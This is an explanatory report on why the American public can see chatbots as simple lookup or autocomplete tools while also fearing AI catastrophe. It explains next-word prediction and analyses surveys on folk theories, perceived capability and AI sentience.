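# How the public can think AI is only autocomplete and still fear AI catastrophe

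## The two beliefs and the background needed to compare them

Public opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) has found two beliefs that seem hard to combine. One is that today's chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language, do something quite simple. The other is that AI may one day threaten human survival. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports that 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human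 survival.

The database and script answers add up to 66%. If 66% and 73% both described the same population at the same time, at least 39% of adults would have to hold both beliefs, because the two shares add up to 139%. However, different people answered the two questions, thirteen months apart, so the sum is a reason to look for an overlap but does not measure one.

A deflationary belief is the view that current AI does something simple, such as retrieving, copying or predicting text, and understands nothing. Catastrophe concern means saying that one is worried about an AI disaster, without giving it a probability or a date. Catastrophe expectation means judging the disaster likely or giving it a probability. The Quinnipiac figure measures concern. "Autocomplete" is a popular word for the deflationary view, but only 28% of the 2025 respondents chose the answer that resembles it, correctly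 saying that the program guesses which words should come next.

### How a language model writes

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical system with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The model writes by next-word prediction. The computer scientist Jonathan May gave a plain account of the procedure soon after ChatGPT appeared. According to May (2023), in *ChatGPT is great at what it's designed to do*, the program takes in the conversation so far, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, chooses one, and does the same again until it stops. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.)

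In an invented example, a language model is given the unfinished sentence "She poured the tea into the" and assigns probabilities of 60% to "cup", 25% to "mug", 10% to "pot" and 5% to "sink", with a negligible chance for any other word. A selection rule then picks one word. The simplest rule always picks the most likely word, "cup". Another rule picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "mug" one time in four. If it picks "mug", the program adds that word to the sentence and the model computes new probabilities for what comes next, perhaps 70% for a full stop, 20% for "and" and 10% for "before". With this rule, the chance of getting "mug and" is 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%. A long answer takes hundreds of such draws, each depending on all the words before it.

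Developers can change how often the program draws less likely words with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability before rescaling, so "cup" rises from 60% to about 83% and "mug" falls from 25% to 14%.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next word of a real passage, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights so that the word that actually followed gets a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. It is −ln(0.60), about 0.5, if the passage went on with "cup", and −ln(0.05), about 3, if it went on with "sink". Pretraining lowers the average penalty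 over an enormous body of text. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin stresses that most of a model's output recombines patterns from many sources and does not come from a table of stored completions. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones.

May saw how this differs from a database when he asked ChatGPT for books about William Henry Harrison, an obscure American president. Most of the titles did not exist or had the wrong author. He repeated the request and got a different list, again mostly wrong. ChatGPT was producing plausible sequences of words, not retrieving titles from a stored list. A program that retrieved a stored answer would have no obvious reason to change it between two identical requests.

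Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers next train it on selected examples of instructions with good responses. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Both steps change the same weights that hold what the model learned from text, so, as Lin points out, the result is not a neutral predictor with a removable layer of politeness on top. The model still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities now favour a helpful reply over a typical continuation.

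Tools extend this further. The software around a model can treat certain outputs as commands, for example to search the web or run code. It carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model continues from there. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, in which researchers connected Codex, an older OpenAI model, to American government genetics databases. GeneGPT looked up information in these databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The database belief is thus partly right about a chatbot with a search function, since the product fetches documents, although the model still composes the reply word by word.

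### Where "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete" came from

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a conference paper about the risks of building ever larger language models. They described such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely those forms are to combine, without reference to meaning. They started from the linguist's view that a language pairs forms with meanings. Because the training data contain only the forms, they argued, a model trained on them has no access to meaning and no intention to communicate. In their view, readers supply the coherence they find in its output, because they cannot help imagining someone behind words in a familiar language.

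Much of the paper concerns what happens when organisations publish such text. It predicts that the text will repeat and amplify prejudice, give extremists an easy supply of propaganda, and circulate without anyone being accountable for its truth. It cites a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine translation turned his "good morning" into the Hebrew for "attack them". The best-known deflationary phrase about AI thus comes from a paper warning that these systems are dangerous, partly because they understand nothing, though the dangers it describes are far less severe than human extinction.

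Emily Bender, the linguist among those who coined "stochastic parrot", later explained the phrase in an interview that Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) published as *Unsafe AI for Education*. She preferred the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, as the source of the image, because the bird presumably has some kind of inner life. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, and Bender used it to explain why the repetition need not be verbatim. A stochastic parrot in her sense therefore does not look up stored answers. She also recalled that in late 2020, when she and her coauthors were writing, developers mostly used language models as components of transcription and translation systems, and the passage on generated text felt risky. She disliked that people deeply invested in AI took the phrase as an insult to the technology and then began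 using it to insult other people.

"Autocomplete" is harder to trace to one text. The word refers to the feature on phones and in search engines that offers to finish what a user is typing, and the comparison is easy to make because that feature also predicts words. One early use is in a personal blog post, The Cleverest's *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023), which called the language models of the time "basically just spicy autocomplete" and nowhere near smart. The blogger also conceded that people who saw these models as a gateway to much more general AI might be right, and repeated a warning that text generators pose an existential threat to democracy through targeted misinformation. One blogger is not evidence about the public, but the post shows that a person can dismiss the present system and fear its effects without seeming to find the two views in conflict.

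When people use either slogan as a complete account of AI, Lin classes it as a folk theory, an informal explanation that people use to make sense of a technology. He accepts that next-word prediction accurately describes the mechanism, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer from the training method how much a finished product can do.

### Four claims that people often run together

The slogans mix up claims about how a system works, what it can do, whether it has a mind, and what later systems will do. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

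AI systems have become much more capable since the slogans appeared. As of December 2026, AI agents, which use tools to work through tasks in many steps, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Infobae (October 2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* that the AI company Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month. In October OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the solutions of hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) discussed the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. Performance is still uneven, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent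 models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

The description of the mechanism is still accurate. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, still measured the progress of its base models, the models produced by pretraining, by how well they predict text they have not seen. "It predicts the next word" was true of the program that invented books about Harrison, and it is still true of the base models used to build far more capable systems. But the phrase gives little information about how good the predictions are or what a developer has built around them.

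Mind attribution is the further judgment that a system has mental capacities such as intentions, memory or feelings. Bender and Lin agree that language models have no inner life, but they disagree about what the models can do. Bender holds that a model handles only the form of language and that any true statement it makes is true by chance. Lin holds that current models lack anything like human experience but show substantial functional understanding, meaning that they use information appropriately across many tasks. The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Bender's claim about chance, since a system that was right only by luck would not produce long proofs that hold at every step. They do not settle whether the system grasps meaning in her sense, because she defines meaning through what a speaker intends to convey. This may matter less to the question of danger than it seems to, because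 a system that can break into a bank's computers is a threat to the bank whether or not it has intentions.

Claims about future AI systems are forecasts, so a person may think chatbots follow scripts and also expect engineers to build something quite different in twenty years.

The 2025 question was about how present chatbots work, and the 2026 question was about what future AI systems could do, so the two opening figures do not logically contradict each other. They are still in some tension, because people ordinarily treat the present state of a technology as evidence about its future. Believing that chatbots only read out stored replies gives someone little reason to expect a threat to human survival, so the fear must come from something else, such as an expectation of very different machines or a distrust of the people who will use them.

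### How to read the survey figures

The best surveys use a probability sample, which a pollster draws at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC run a polling centre, AP-NORC, whose *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes such a survey. NORC picked 1,165 American adults at random from AmeriSpeak, its standing panel. For a July survey of voters, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) instead used random digit dialing, in which live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers.

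Random selection lets a pollster calculate a margin of error, the range within which chance alone is likely to move a result. For a share near 50% in a simple random sample of 1,165 people, the usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,165), gives 2.9 percentage points. AP-NORC reports 3.7 because it also accounts for the precision lost to weighting and the sample design. If AP-NORC could repeat the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within 3.7 points of what a survey of everyone would find. The margin is wider for subgroups and roughly doubles for a quarter of the sample. Comparing two separate polls combines the chance error of both, so a gap of less than about 5 points between two surveys of this size may be due to chance alone.

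The margin leaves out other kinds of error, including any effect of the question's wording and any bias from people not taking part. In the AP-NORC survey, about 25% of the households NORC approached had joined the panel, and about 30% of the panel members it invited completed the interview, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. Pollsters weight the answers to match the population on known traits such as age and education, and hope that this also corrects for traits they can't observe.

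An opt-in panel depends much more heavily on that hope. It is a pool of volunteers, usually online, from which the pollster selects and weights respondents to resemble the population. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being in the pool, so a margin of error for such a survey assumes that the weights have removed every relevant difference between volunteers and everyone else. People who sign up for online surveys may well differ from others in how much they use AI. A larger panel reduces chance error but doesn't correct for that difference.

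## How people think chatbots work

In an August 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, 2,301 American adults chose among four descriptions of what a chatbot does when asked a question. Of these, 45% said it looks up the answer in a database, 28% that it guesses the next word, 21% that it follows a script, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Mishra, an education scholar, worked out these figures from the survey's public dataset.

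Only a minority of people, therefore, believe that chatbots work like autocomplete. The 28% figure probably overstates how many think AI is *only* autocomplete, because it includes people who know how language models write and are still impressed by them. Most people who think chatbots are simple seem to imagine a machine that fetches stored text.

If people believe a chatbot guesses words, they can expect that it may well guess wrong, but if they believe it looks up exact answers, they should expect it to be right as long as its database is. This is why Mishra worries that the database belief leads people to trust chatbots too much. People who hold it think the machine is simpler than it is, and probably also more reliable.

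### How firmly people hold these beliefs

Most respondents (86%) correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% chose the most accurate answer about how AI systems learn to write, which is that they read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates, frequent users and the youngest adults were more likely to be right, and older people tended to choose the programmers' rules.

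39% of adults were right about how chatbots learn and only 28% about how they answer, so at least 11% knew that a chatbot learns from text but did not think it answers by predicting words. They may imagine that the chatbot stores all the text it has read and searches through it.

The poll gives less evidence of how many respondents had any view before they were asked. The shares for the four descriptions add up to 100%, so no one was counted as not knowing. Respondents who had never thought about the matter had to pick something, and random picks would give each description about 25%. With a margin of error of 3.2 points, the 28% for next-word guessing is hard to distinguish from chance. The 45% for the database is well above chance, so many people either already held that view or found it the most natural answer once they saw it.

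Many people will say they don't know when a poll gives them that option. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, 34% correctly said "large language model" and 48% said they weren't sure. A person can understand a technology without knowing its abbreviation, but the result suggests that many Searchlight respondents would also have chosen "not sure" if they had been offered it.

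Experience with chatbots made almost no difference to beliefs about how they answer. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database. If these are the 30% of respondents who said they use chatbots at least sometimes, the figures for everyone else must be about 28% and 45%. The margin of error for a group that size is roughly 6 points, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one. This makes some sense, because users see only their question and a fluent reply, which a lookup could also produce.

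The belief that chatbots look up answers in a database more likely comes from people's familiarity with search engines and other computer programs than from using chatbots like search engines. In *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (March 2025), the Imagining the Digital Future Center, an American research centre, reported that two-thirds of American users use them this way. But users don't hold the belief more often than non-users, as we would expect if this habit produced it. People can carry the idea over from programs they already know, even if they have never tried a chatbot.

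The pollsters also asked about "hallucination", the usual term for an AI system making something up. 51% picked that meaning, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Users did slightly worse than non-users, at 49% against 52%. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can invent things. This probably goes too far, because the question tested jargon, and a person may have caught a chatbot inventing a fact without knowing the word for it.

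### What people say when they explain it themselves

Interviews give a better idea of what people may mean by "database". *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews conducted in July and August 2023 with 19 chatbot users, 18 of whom used ChatGPT. The researchers asked each user to draw what happens between sending a message and getting a reply, and to explain the drawing aloud.

Eight people described a program that picks keywords out of the question, searches the internet or a database for them and combines what it finds. The researchers called this a "super searcher". Six described a single trained model that produces the reply word by word according to probabilities, which the researchers called a "stochastic parrot". Four more had only a vague notion that a message goes in and an answer comes out, which one of them called "some kinds of magic I don't know".

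All six people who described word-by-word prediction had technical backgrounds. But three others with technical backgrounds did not describe it, and one of them gave a very clear version of the search theory. She thought ChatGPT would break her question into keywords and then "start searching in their database, trying to find an answer".

Many of those who believed in a super searcher expected the program to gather material and put it together rather than find a ready-made answer. The Searchlight survey had no such option, so people with this idea would probably have chosen the database, even though the words "exact answer" don't fit their view. The 45% may therefore include both people who imagine a table of stored answers and people who imagine a search engine that writes a summary, which is roughly what a chatbot with web search does.

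The interviewees also combined ideas that the survey treated as alternatives. One man imagined rules that match keywords to a database, which is partly a script and partly a lookup. Another assumed that humans helped produce the replies. He was the only participant who used Microsoft's Bing Chat instead of ChatGPT, and Bing Chat did search the web.

Other interviews from that time contain similar mixtures. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), some participants guessed that an AI chat was summarising the top results of a web search, and others had no clear idea where its answers came from. Four interviewees in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data from the internet, but their accounts also allowed for predictive algorithms. These groups are too small to show how common each idea was, even in 2023, but they make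 it doubtful that the public divides neatly into people who think chatbots are databases and people who think they are autocomplete.

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study where such folk theories come from. It found that people form them by interpreting terms they have heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects.

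People can easily draw the wrong conclusions from their conversations with chatbots. One woman in the 2023 interviews believed that ChatGPT had adapted to her personally, because its answers got much better during a conversation. The answers may well have improved, but a simpler explanation is that the model had more text to go on as the conversation grew, while its weights stayed the same.

### Twelve thousand metaphors

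*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest record of how people describe AI in their own words. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of twelve months from Prolific, an opt-in panel. They asked participants, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". The researchers told participants that they cared more about how people were thinking than about accuracy.

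To keep out answers written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting. They also asked ChatGPT the same question 100 times and discarded 276 submitted answers that were too similar to one of its replies. This left 11,790 metaphors.

They then used a language model to turn each metaphor into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering algorithm sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups, and the researchers merged related groups by hand until 20 remained. For example, they put "stringing together ideas" and "a chef combining ingredients" under "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover metaphor to the nearest group if it was close enough, which brought the share of metaphors in a group to about 90%. The groups depend partly on judgment, so another team might have grouped the metaphors differently.

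The largest groups compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Others compared it to an assistant or a robot (8% each); a computer (7%); a library or a force shaping the future (5% each); and a genie, a mirror or a child (4% each). The smallest groups compared it to a synthesizer or a teacher (3% each); a friend, an animal, a lifeform or an unexplored realm (2% each); a god or a folklore character (1% each); and a thief (0.5%).

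The search engine and library groups are the closest to the database belief. Together they make up 14% of the metaphors, far below the 45% of people who chose the database in 2025. The samples and dates differ, but the form of the question probably explains more of the gap. People who can give any answer come up with many different metaphors, and some, such as a calculator or a personal assistant, don't clearly indicate where they think the answers come from. Someone who compared AI to a calculator in 2023 could consistently have picked the database from a list of four options in 2025.

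There was no parrot group, and the closest was the mirror group, which covers anything that reflects, imitates or mimics people. One person in it called AI a mimic that has learned which words are supposed to go together. Among the other published examples, one person wrote "Its a computer predicting the next word" and added that it has no understanding, another compared AI to a copy machine, and a third wrote that humans and AI are "just different breeds of parrots". Such answers were evidently too few or too varied to form their own group.

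They may be even rarer in the general population. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but about two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, a much larger share than among American adults. Graduates also did better on the Searchlight question about how AI learns.

The data allow a rough check on Mishra's worry about trust. After controlling for age, gender, race, AI use and other factors, the researchers found that people who chose a search-engine metaphor trusted AI very slightly less, by about 0.1 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence, because people can compare AI to a search engine without believing that it retrieves exact answers, but it does not support the idea that the lookup belief makes people especially trusting.

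The share of human-like metaphors for AI rose by 34% during the study. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers, search engines and mirrors became less common. The researchers used a language model to estimate how likely "he", "she" and "it" were to replace "AI" in each metaphor, and counted the metaphor as human-like if "he" and "she" together were more likely than "it". For example, "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher".

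A similar automatic method scored how warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. These scores are unreliable for single answers. For example, the remark about a computer that predicts the next word and understands nothing was scored as slightly warm. The scores also measure the wording of a comparison, and a person who calls AI an assistant may not think it has a mind.

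Few of these answers mentioned danger. Thieves were the only group with a negative average score for warmth, and they made up half of one percent of answers. But the question was about how AI works, and someone explaining how a car engine works wouldn't normally mention road deaths. One participant who did mention danger combined the two beliefs that seem hard to reconcile, comparing AI to a golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend. The participant wrote that it "imitates life, but has none of its own" and has no intelligence or will, yet will inevitably turn on its creator and destroy them. One answer among almost 12,000 can't show how common the combination is.

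### More recent evidence, and evidence from other countries

People were still new to chatbots when they came up with these metaphors. Pew Research Center found that 72% of Americans had heard at least a little about chatbots in August 2024, and 87% had by February 2026.

In February 2026, Pew also asked 5,119 American adults from its standing panel to name, in their own words, the first technology that comes to mind when they think of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers into categories in *What do Americans think AI is?* About three in ten people named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Some 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, 6% mentioned generative AI or large language models, and 3% named search engines. A further 4% gave a negative opinion of AI.

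A person can name ChatGPT and still think it looks things up, so the low figure for search engines is not evidence against the database belief. The figures are more useful for testing a simple explanation of the puzzle, that people who fear AI are picturing film robots rather than the chatbots they consider simple. Robots are not the first thing most Americans associate with AI, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a poll question about threats to humanity may bring quite different images to mind than a question about "AI" alone.

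The closest thing to a newer metaphor survey is a playful question in YouGov's April 2026 poll, which asked respondents to rank five animals by how "AI-like" they seemed. A quarter ranked ants first, bees had the best average rank, and half ranked llamas last. YouGov interprets this as a public intuition that AI is about networks and coordination, but one question about animals is weak evidence for that.

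Evidence from other countries is thinner and mostly about chatbot use. The British consumer organisation Which? found in September 2025 that 47% of UK adults had used ChatGPT to search the internet. It also found that 24% used AI search tools at least a few times a week, while 82% used traditional search engines that often. Many British people have therefore had the chance to think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine, but these figures don't show whether they do.

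None of these surveys offered "parrot" as an answer, and the closest option to "autocomplete" was Searchlight's, about guessing the next words. To measure how many people really believe that chatbots give stored answers, a survey question would need a "don't know" option and a separate answer for programs that search and then summarise.

### How far each belief is right

Lin's paper on six misconceptions is useful for judging these beliefs, though it is a conceptual analysis and gives no figures for how many people hold them. Each misconception starts from something true:

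- Language models are just autocomplete or stochastic parrots.
- They produce the average of the internet.
- They only memorise their training data.
- They remember everything about a user, or nothing.
- Training with human feedback adds a removable filter to a neutral core.
- They think like humans, or understand nothing at all.

The database belief is closest to the claim about memorised data. In response, Lin distinguishes three places where a chatbot can hold information. The weights contain a compressed, imperfect trace of the training text. The context contains the current conversation and any documents the program has added to it. External storage, the only one of the three that resembles a database, contains things like user profiles, files and search indexes.

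Retrieving documents can make a chatbot much more accurate. Giving retrieved documents to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, improved its accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0% on FreshQA, a test of factual questions. People who think of a chatbot as a super searcher are therefore right about an important part of many current products, but they are wrong if they think it can only answer with what it finds.

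A chatbot could not work by looking up exact answers in a table, because there are too many possible questions. With a vocabulary of just 1,000 words, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible strings of 20 words. If only one in 10³⁰ of these were a sensible question, there would still be 10³⁰ questions, far more than all the world's computers could store answers to. Chatbots routinely reply to questions that nobody has asked before, so they must be able to compose answers.

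AI tools do sometimes copy their training text. One person interviewed in 2023 typed a classmate's name while using Copilot, an AI tool that completes computer code, and it filled in the classmate's school ID number. Lin advises checking whether a given output matches the training text instead of assuming that all outputs are copies or that none are.

The belief that chatbots follow a script is correct for many older customer-service bots and partly true of newer chatbots. Developers usually give a chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the program places before the conversation. Some products also replace the model's words. In the official app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. For most questions, though, nobody has written the reply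 in advance.

Only 6% of people believed that a human writes each answer. The 23% who thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions were partly right about one stage of training, in which humans contribute examples and ratings, but a model learns mostly from ordinary text. The 33% who thought that chatbots follow rules written by programmers had the least basis for their answer, since a model learns grammar and facts as training adjusts its weights to fit text.

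People who compare AI to a mirror or an echo chamber come close to what Lin calls the "average of the internet" view. They are right that a model picks up the habits and prejudices of its training text, but it learns a range of possible continuations, not an average. In the tea example, the model had learned the unlikely "sink" as well as the likely "cup". Lin attributes the bland tone of many chatbots largely to developers' choices, such as a low temperature setting and training that rewards cautious phrasing.

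Of the four descriptions, only autocomplete matches the mechanism, but it is a poor guide to what a finished product can do. PaperQA2, a system from 2024, combined a language model, which wrote by repeatedly predicting the next word, with tools for finding and reading scientific papers. On a test about the scientific literature, 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 73.8% for experts with PhD-level training who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

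The phrase "stochastic parrot" has the same strength and weakness. Lin adds that treating models as mere parrots leads people to understate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

One woman in the 2023 interviews missed a risk because she misunderstood how ChatGPT used her messages. She thought it used them only to judge how satisfied she was with its answers, so she could not see how her zip code might turn up in a reply to somebody else. The researchers explained to 16 participants that models can memorise training data and leak it. Four were surprised and became more worried about what they had shared, but most of the others remained unconcerned, usually because they thought they had not told the chatbot anything sensitive.

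## How capable and how mindlike people judge current AI to be

People can have a simple picture of how chatbots work and still rate AI's abilities highly. In a July 2026 YouGov survey of 1,110 American adult citizens, 33% said AI currently thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, and YouGov puts the margin of error at about 4 points. A gap of less than about 6 points between two answers could be due to chance, so opinion is about evenly divided between "better" and "worse".

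Whether more respondents rate AI above people or below them depends on the kind of thinking. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI does better than people and 18% said worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse, a gap that is again small enough to be chance. On questions that require creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse.

People who think a chatbot looks up its answers would probably rank its abilities in this order, since a database is good for facts and useless for invention. But a third of respondents rated AI above people at complex reasoning, which a program that only looked things up couldn't do. The old idea that computers are good at facts and bad at art would produce the same order. The pollster didn't publish a breakdown by how respondents think AI works, so the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

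YouGov also asked whether AI thinks better or worse than particular kinds of people. "Better" led "worse" by 45 points for the average toddler, 27 for the average high school student, 2 for the average computer programmer and 1 for the average college professor. A 45-point lead means that at most 73% said AI thinks better than a toddler. Some of the rest may have meant that a program doesn't think at all, however well it answers questions.

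Comparisons with famous people are less useful because the answers partly reflect what respondents think of the person. Of the respondents, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say this about Trump. But respondents also compared AI with themselves, and those who said it thinks better than they do outnumbered those who said it thinks worse.

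People who use AI a lot were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to say that it beats humans on each of facts, reasoning and creativity. But in the Searchlight survey, regular users gave almost the same descriptions of how chatbots answer as everyone else. Heavy use thus seems to go with a higher opinion of what AI can do, but not with a different idea of how it works. This doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who already think well of AI are likely to use it more.

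### Which tasks people think AI can do

In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026, 47% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information, 38% to create original ideas, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical decisions. Most respondents (64%) had little or no trust in it to make ethical decisions. Some of that distrust may not be about ability, since a person can think that AI would reason well about a moral problem and still want a human to decide.

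The 47% who trusted AI's accuracy are a smaller share than might be expected if almost half the public really believed that chatbots look up exact answers and concluded that those answers are accurate. Another 45% had little or no trust in AI's accuracy. Either the people who believe chatbots use a database doubt that its contents are right, or they don't apply that belief when they think about trust.

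In the same survey, respondents compared AI with people who do a job professionally. Each respondent rated a random 15 of 22 tasks, first for AI now and then for AI in ten years. The table shows ten of the tasks, combining "much better" with "somewhat better" and "much worse" with "somewhat worse".

| Task | Better than professionals now | Worse now | Better in ten years | Worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
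| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| Predicting weather patterns | 33% | 22% | 40% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 38% | 31% | 34% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% | 41% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 51% | 17% | 45% |
| Conducting therapy | 10% | 55% | 14% | 50% |
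| Judging court cases | 10% | 57% | 13% | 52% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% | 13% | 56% |

Nearly half of respondents rated AI above professional translators, and more rated it above professional programmers than below them. Respondents rated it much lower at work that depends on judging or understanding people.

The shares for these tasks barely change in the columns for ten years from now. Driving and medical diagnosis improve most, by 8 or 9 points, and opinion on translation doesn't improve at all. Most people who thought AI was bad at ethical decisions seem to have expected it to stay that way until 2036. These answers give little support to one way of reconciling the two beliefs in this report's title, which is that people think little of today's AI but expect something far more powerful later. The survey came before the famous AI proofs of autumn 2026, so the low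 figures for scientific research may be out of date.

### Whether people think AI has a mind

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish between the "intelligence" (such as reasoning and planning) and the "experience" (such as emotions and consciousness) that people attribute to AI. Someone who attributes a lot of intelligence to AI but no experience holds only part of the deflationary belief.

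The highest estimate of how many people attribute experience to AI comes from an earlier survey by two of these researchers, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), they asked a stratified sample of 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could be conscious, and whether it could have other mental states, such as plans or emotions. Two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it. Colombatto concluded that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

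That claim is stronger than the answers support. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 100, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The 67% includes everyone who allowed any possibility that ChatGPT has experiences, even those who thought it almost certainly doesn't. The other 33% ruled it out.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. Colombatto said in *Tool or conscious entity?*, an article in the university's student newspaper, Imprint, that they had expected the opposite. Frequent use could make ChatGPT seem more conscious because users have more conversations with something that writes like a person, even though they also run into more of its mistakes. People inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may also enjoy using it more.

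Since 2021, the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run a larger survey, called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), to track how Americans see AI as a moral and social being. Sentience here means the capacity to have good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 responses in all. The polling company Ipsos recruited the first sample online to match census estimates, rather than drawing it at random.

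In 2023, 18.8% of respondents said that some AI was already sentient, 42.2% said that none was, and 39.0% weren't sure. The Sentience Institute had found a similar share, 18.1%, who believed some AI was sentient in 2021. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but its first months made no significant difference to this belief. However, Pauketat (2026) notes in *2025 End of Year Summary* that people's perceptions of mind in AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. Hundreds of millions of people have since talked to a chatbot that can describe its feelings on request. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but Pauketat's summary gives no new figure for sentience, and the home page of the institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* still cites the 2023 dataset.

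Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they put the same questions to 825 American adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels, for example, pleasure or pain.

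The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, compared with 1% for the median researcher. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 12%, so a minority in both groups must have given high probabilities. For 2034 the medians were 30% for the public and 25% for researchers, and for 2100 they were 60% and 70%. The median chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 25% among the public and 10% among researchers. Overall, the forecasts of the two groups did not differ significantly.

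The three surveys' figures of 67%, 19% and 5% are more compatible than they look. A person who sees a 5% chance that AI has experiences could rate ChatGPT slightly above the bottom of Colombatto and Fleming's scale, and so count among the 67%. The same person would probably say "no" or "not sure" if the Sentience Institute asked whether any AI is sentient. The surveys also used different terms, and AIMS asked about AI in general rather than ChatGPT. Together, they suggest that in 2023 and 2024 most Americans doubted that AI had feelings, many wouldn't rule it out, and perhaps one in five believed it.

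Dreksler and colleagues also asked which jobs an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a human. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but no ability on the list had a majority among researchers. YouGov's respondents gave AI some of its lowest ratings for therapy, judging court cases and writing novels. Some people may therefore doubt AI's ability at these jobs because they doubt that it can feel, although different people answered the two surveys, almost two years apart.

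### Teaching people about next-word prediction

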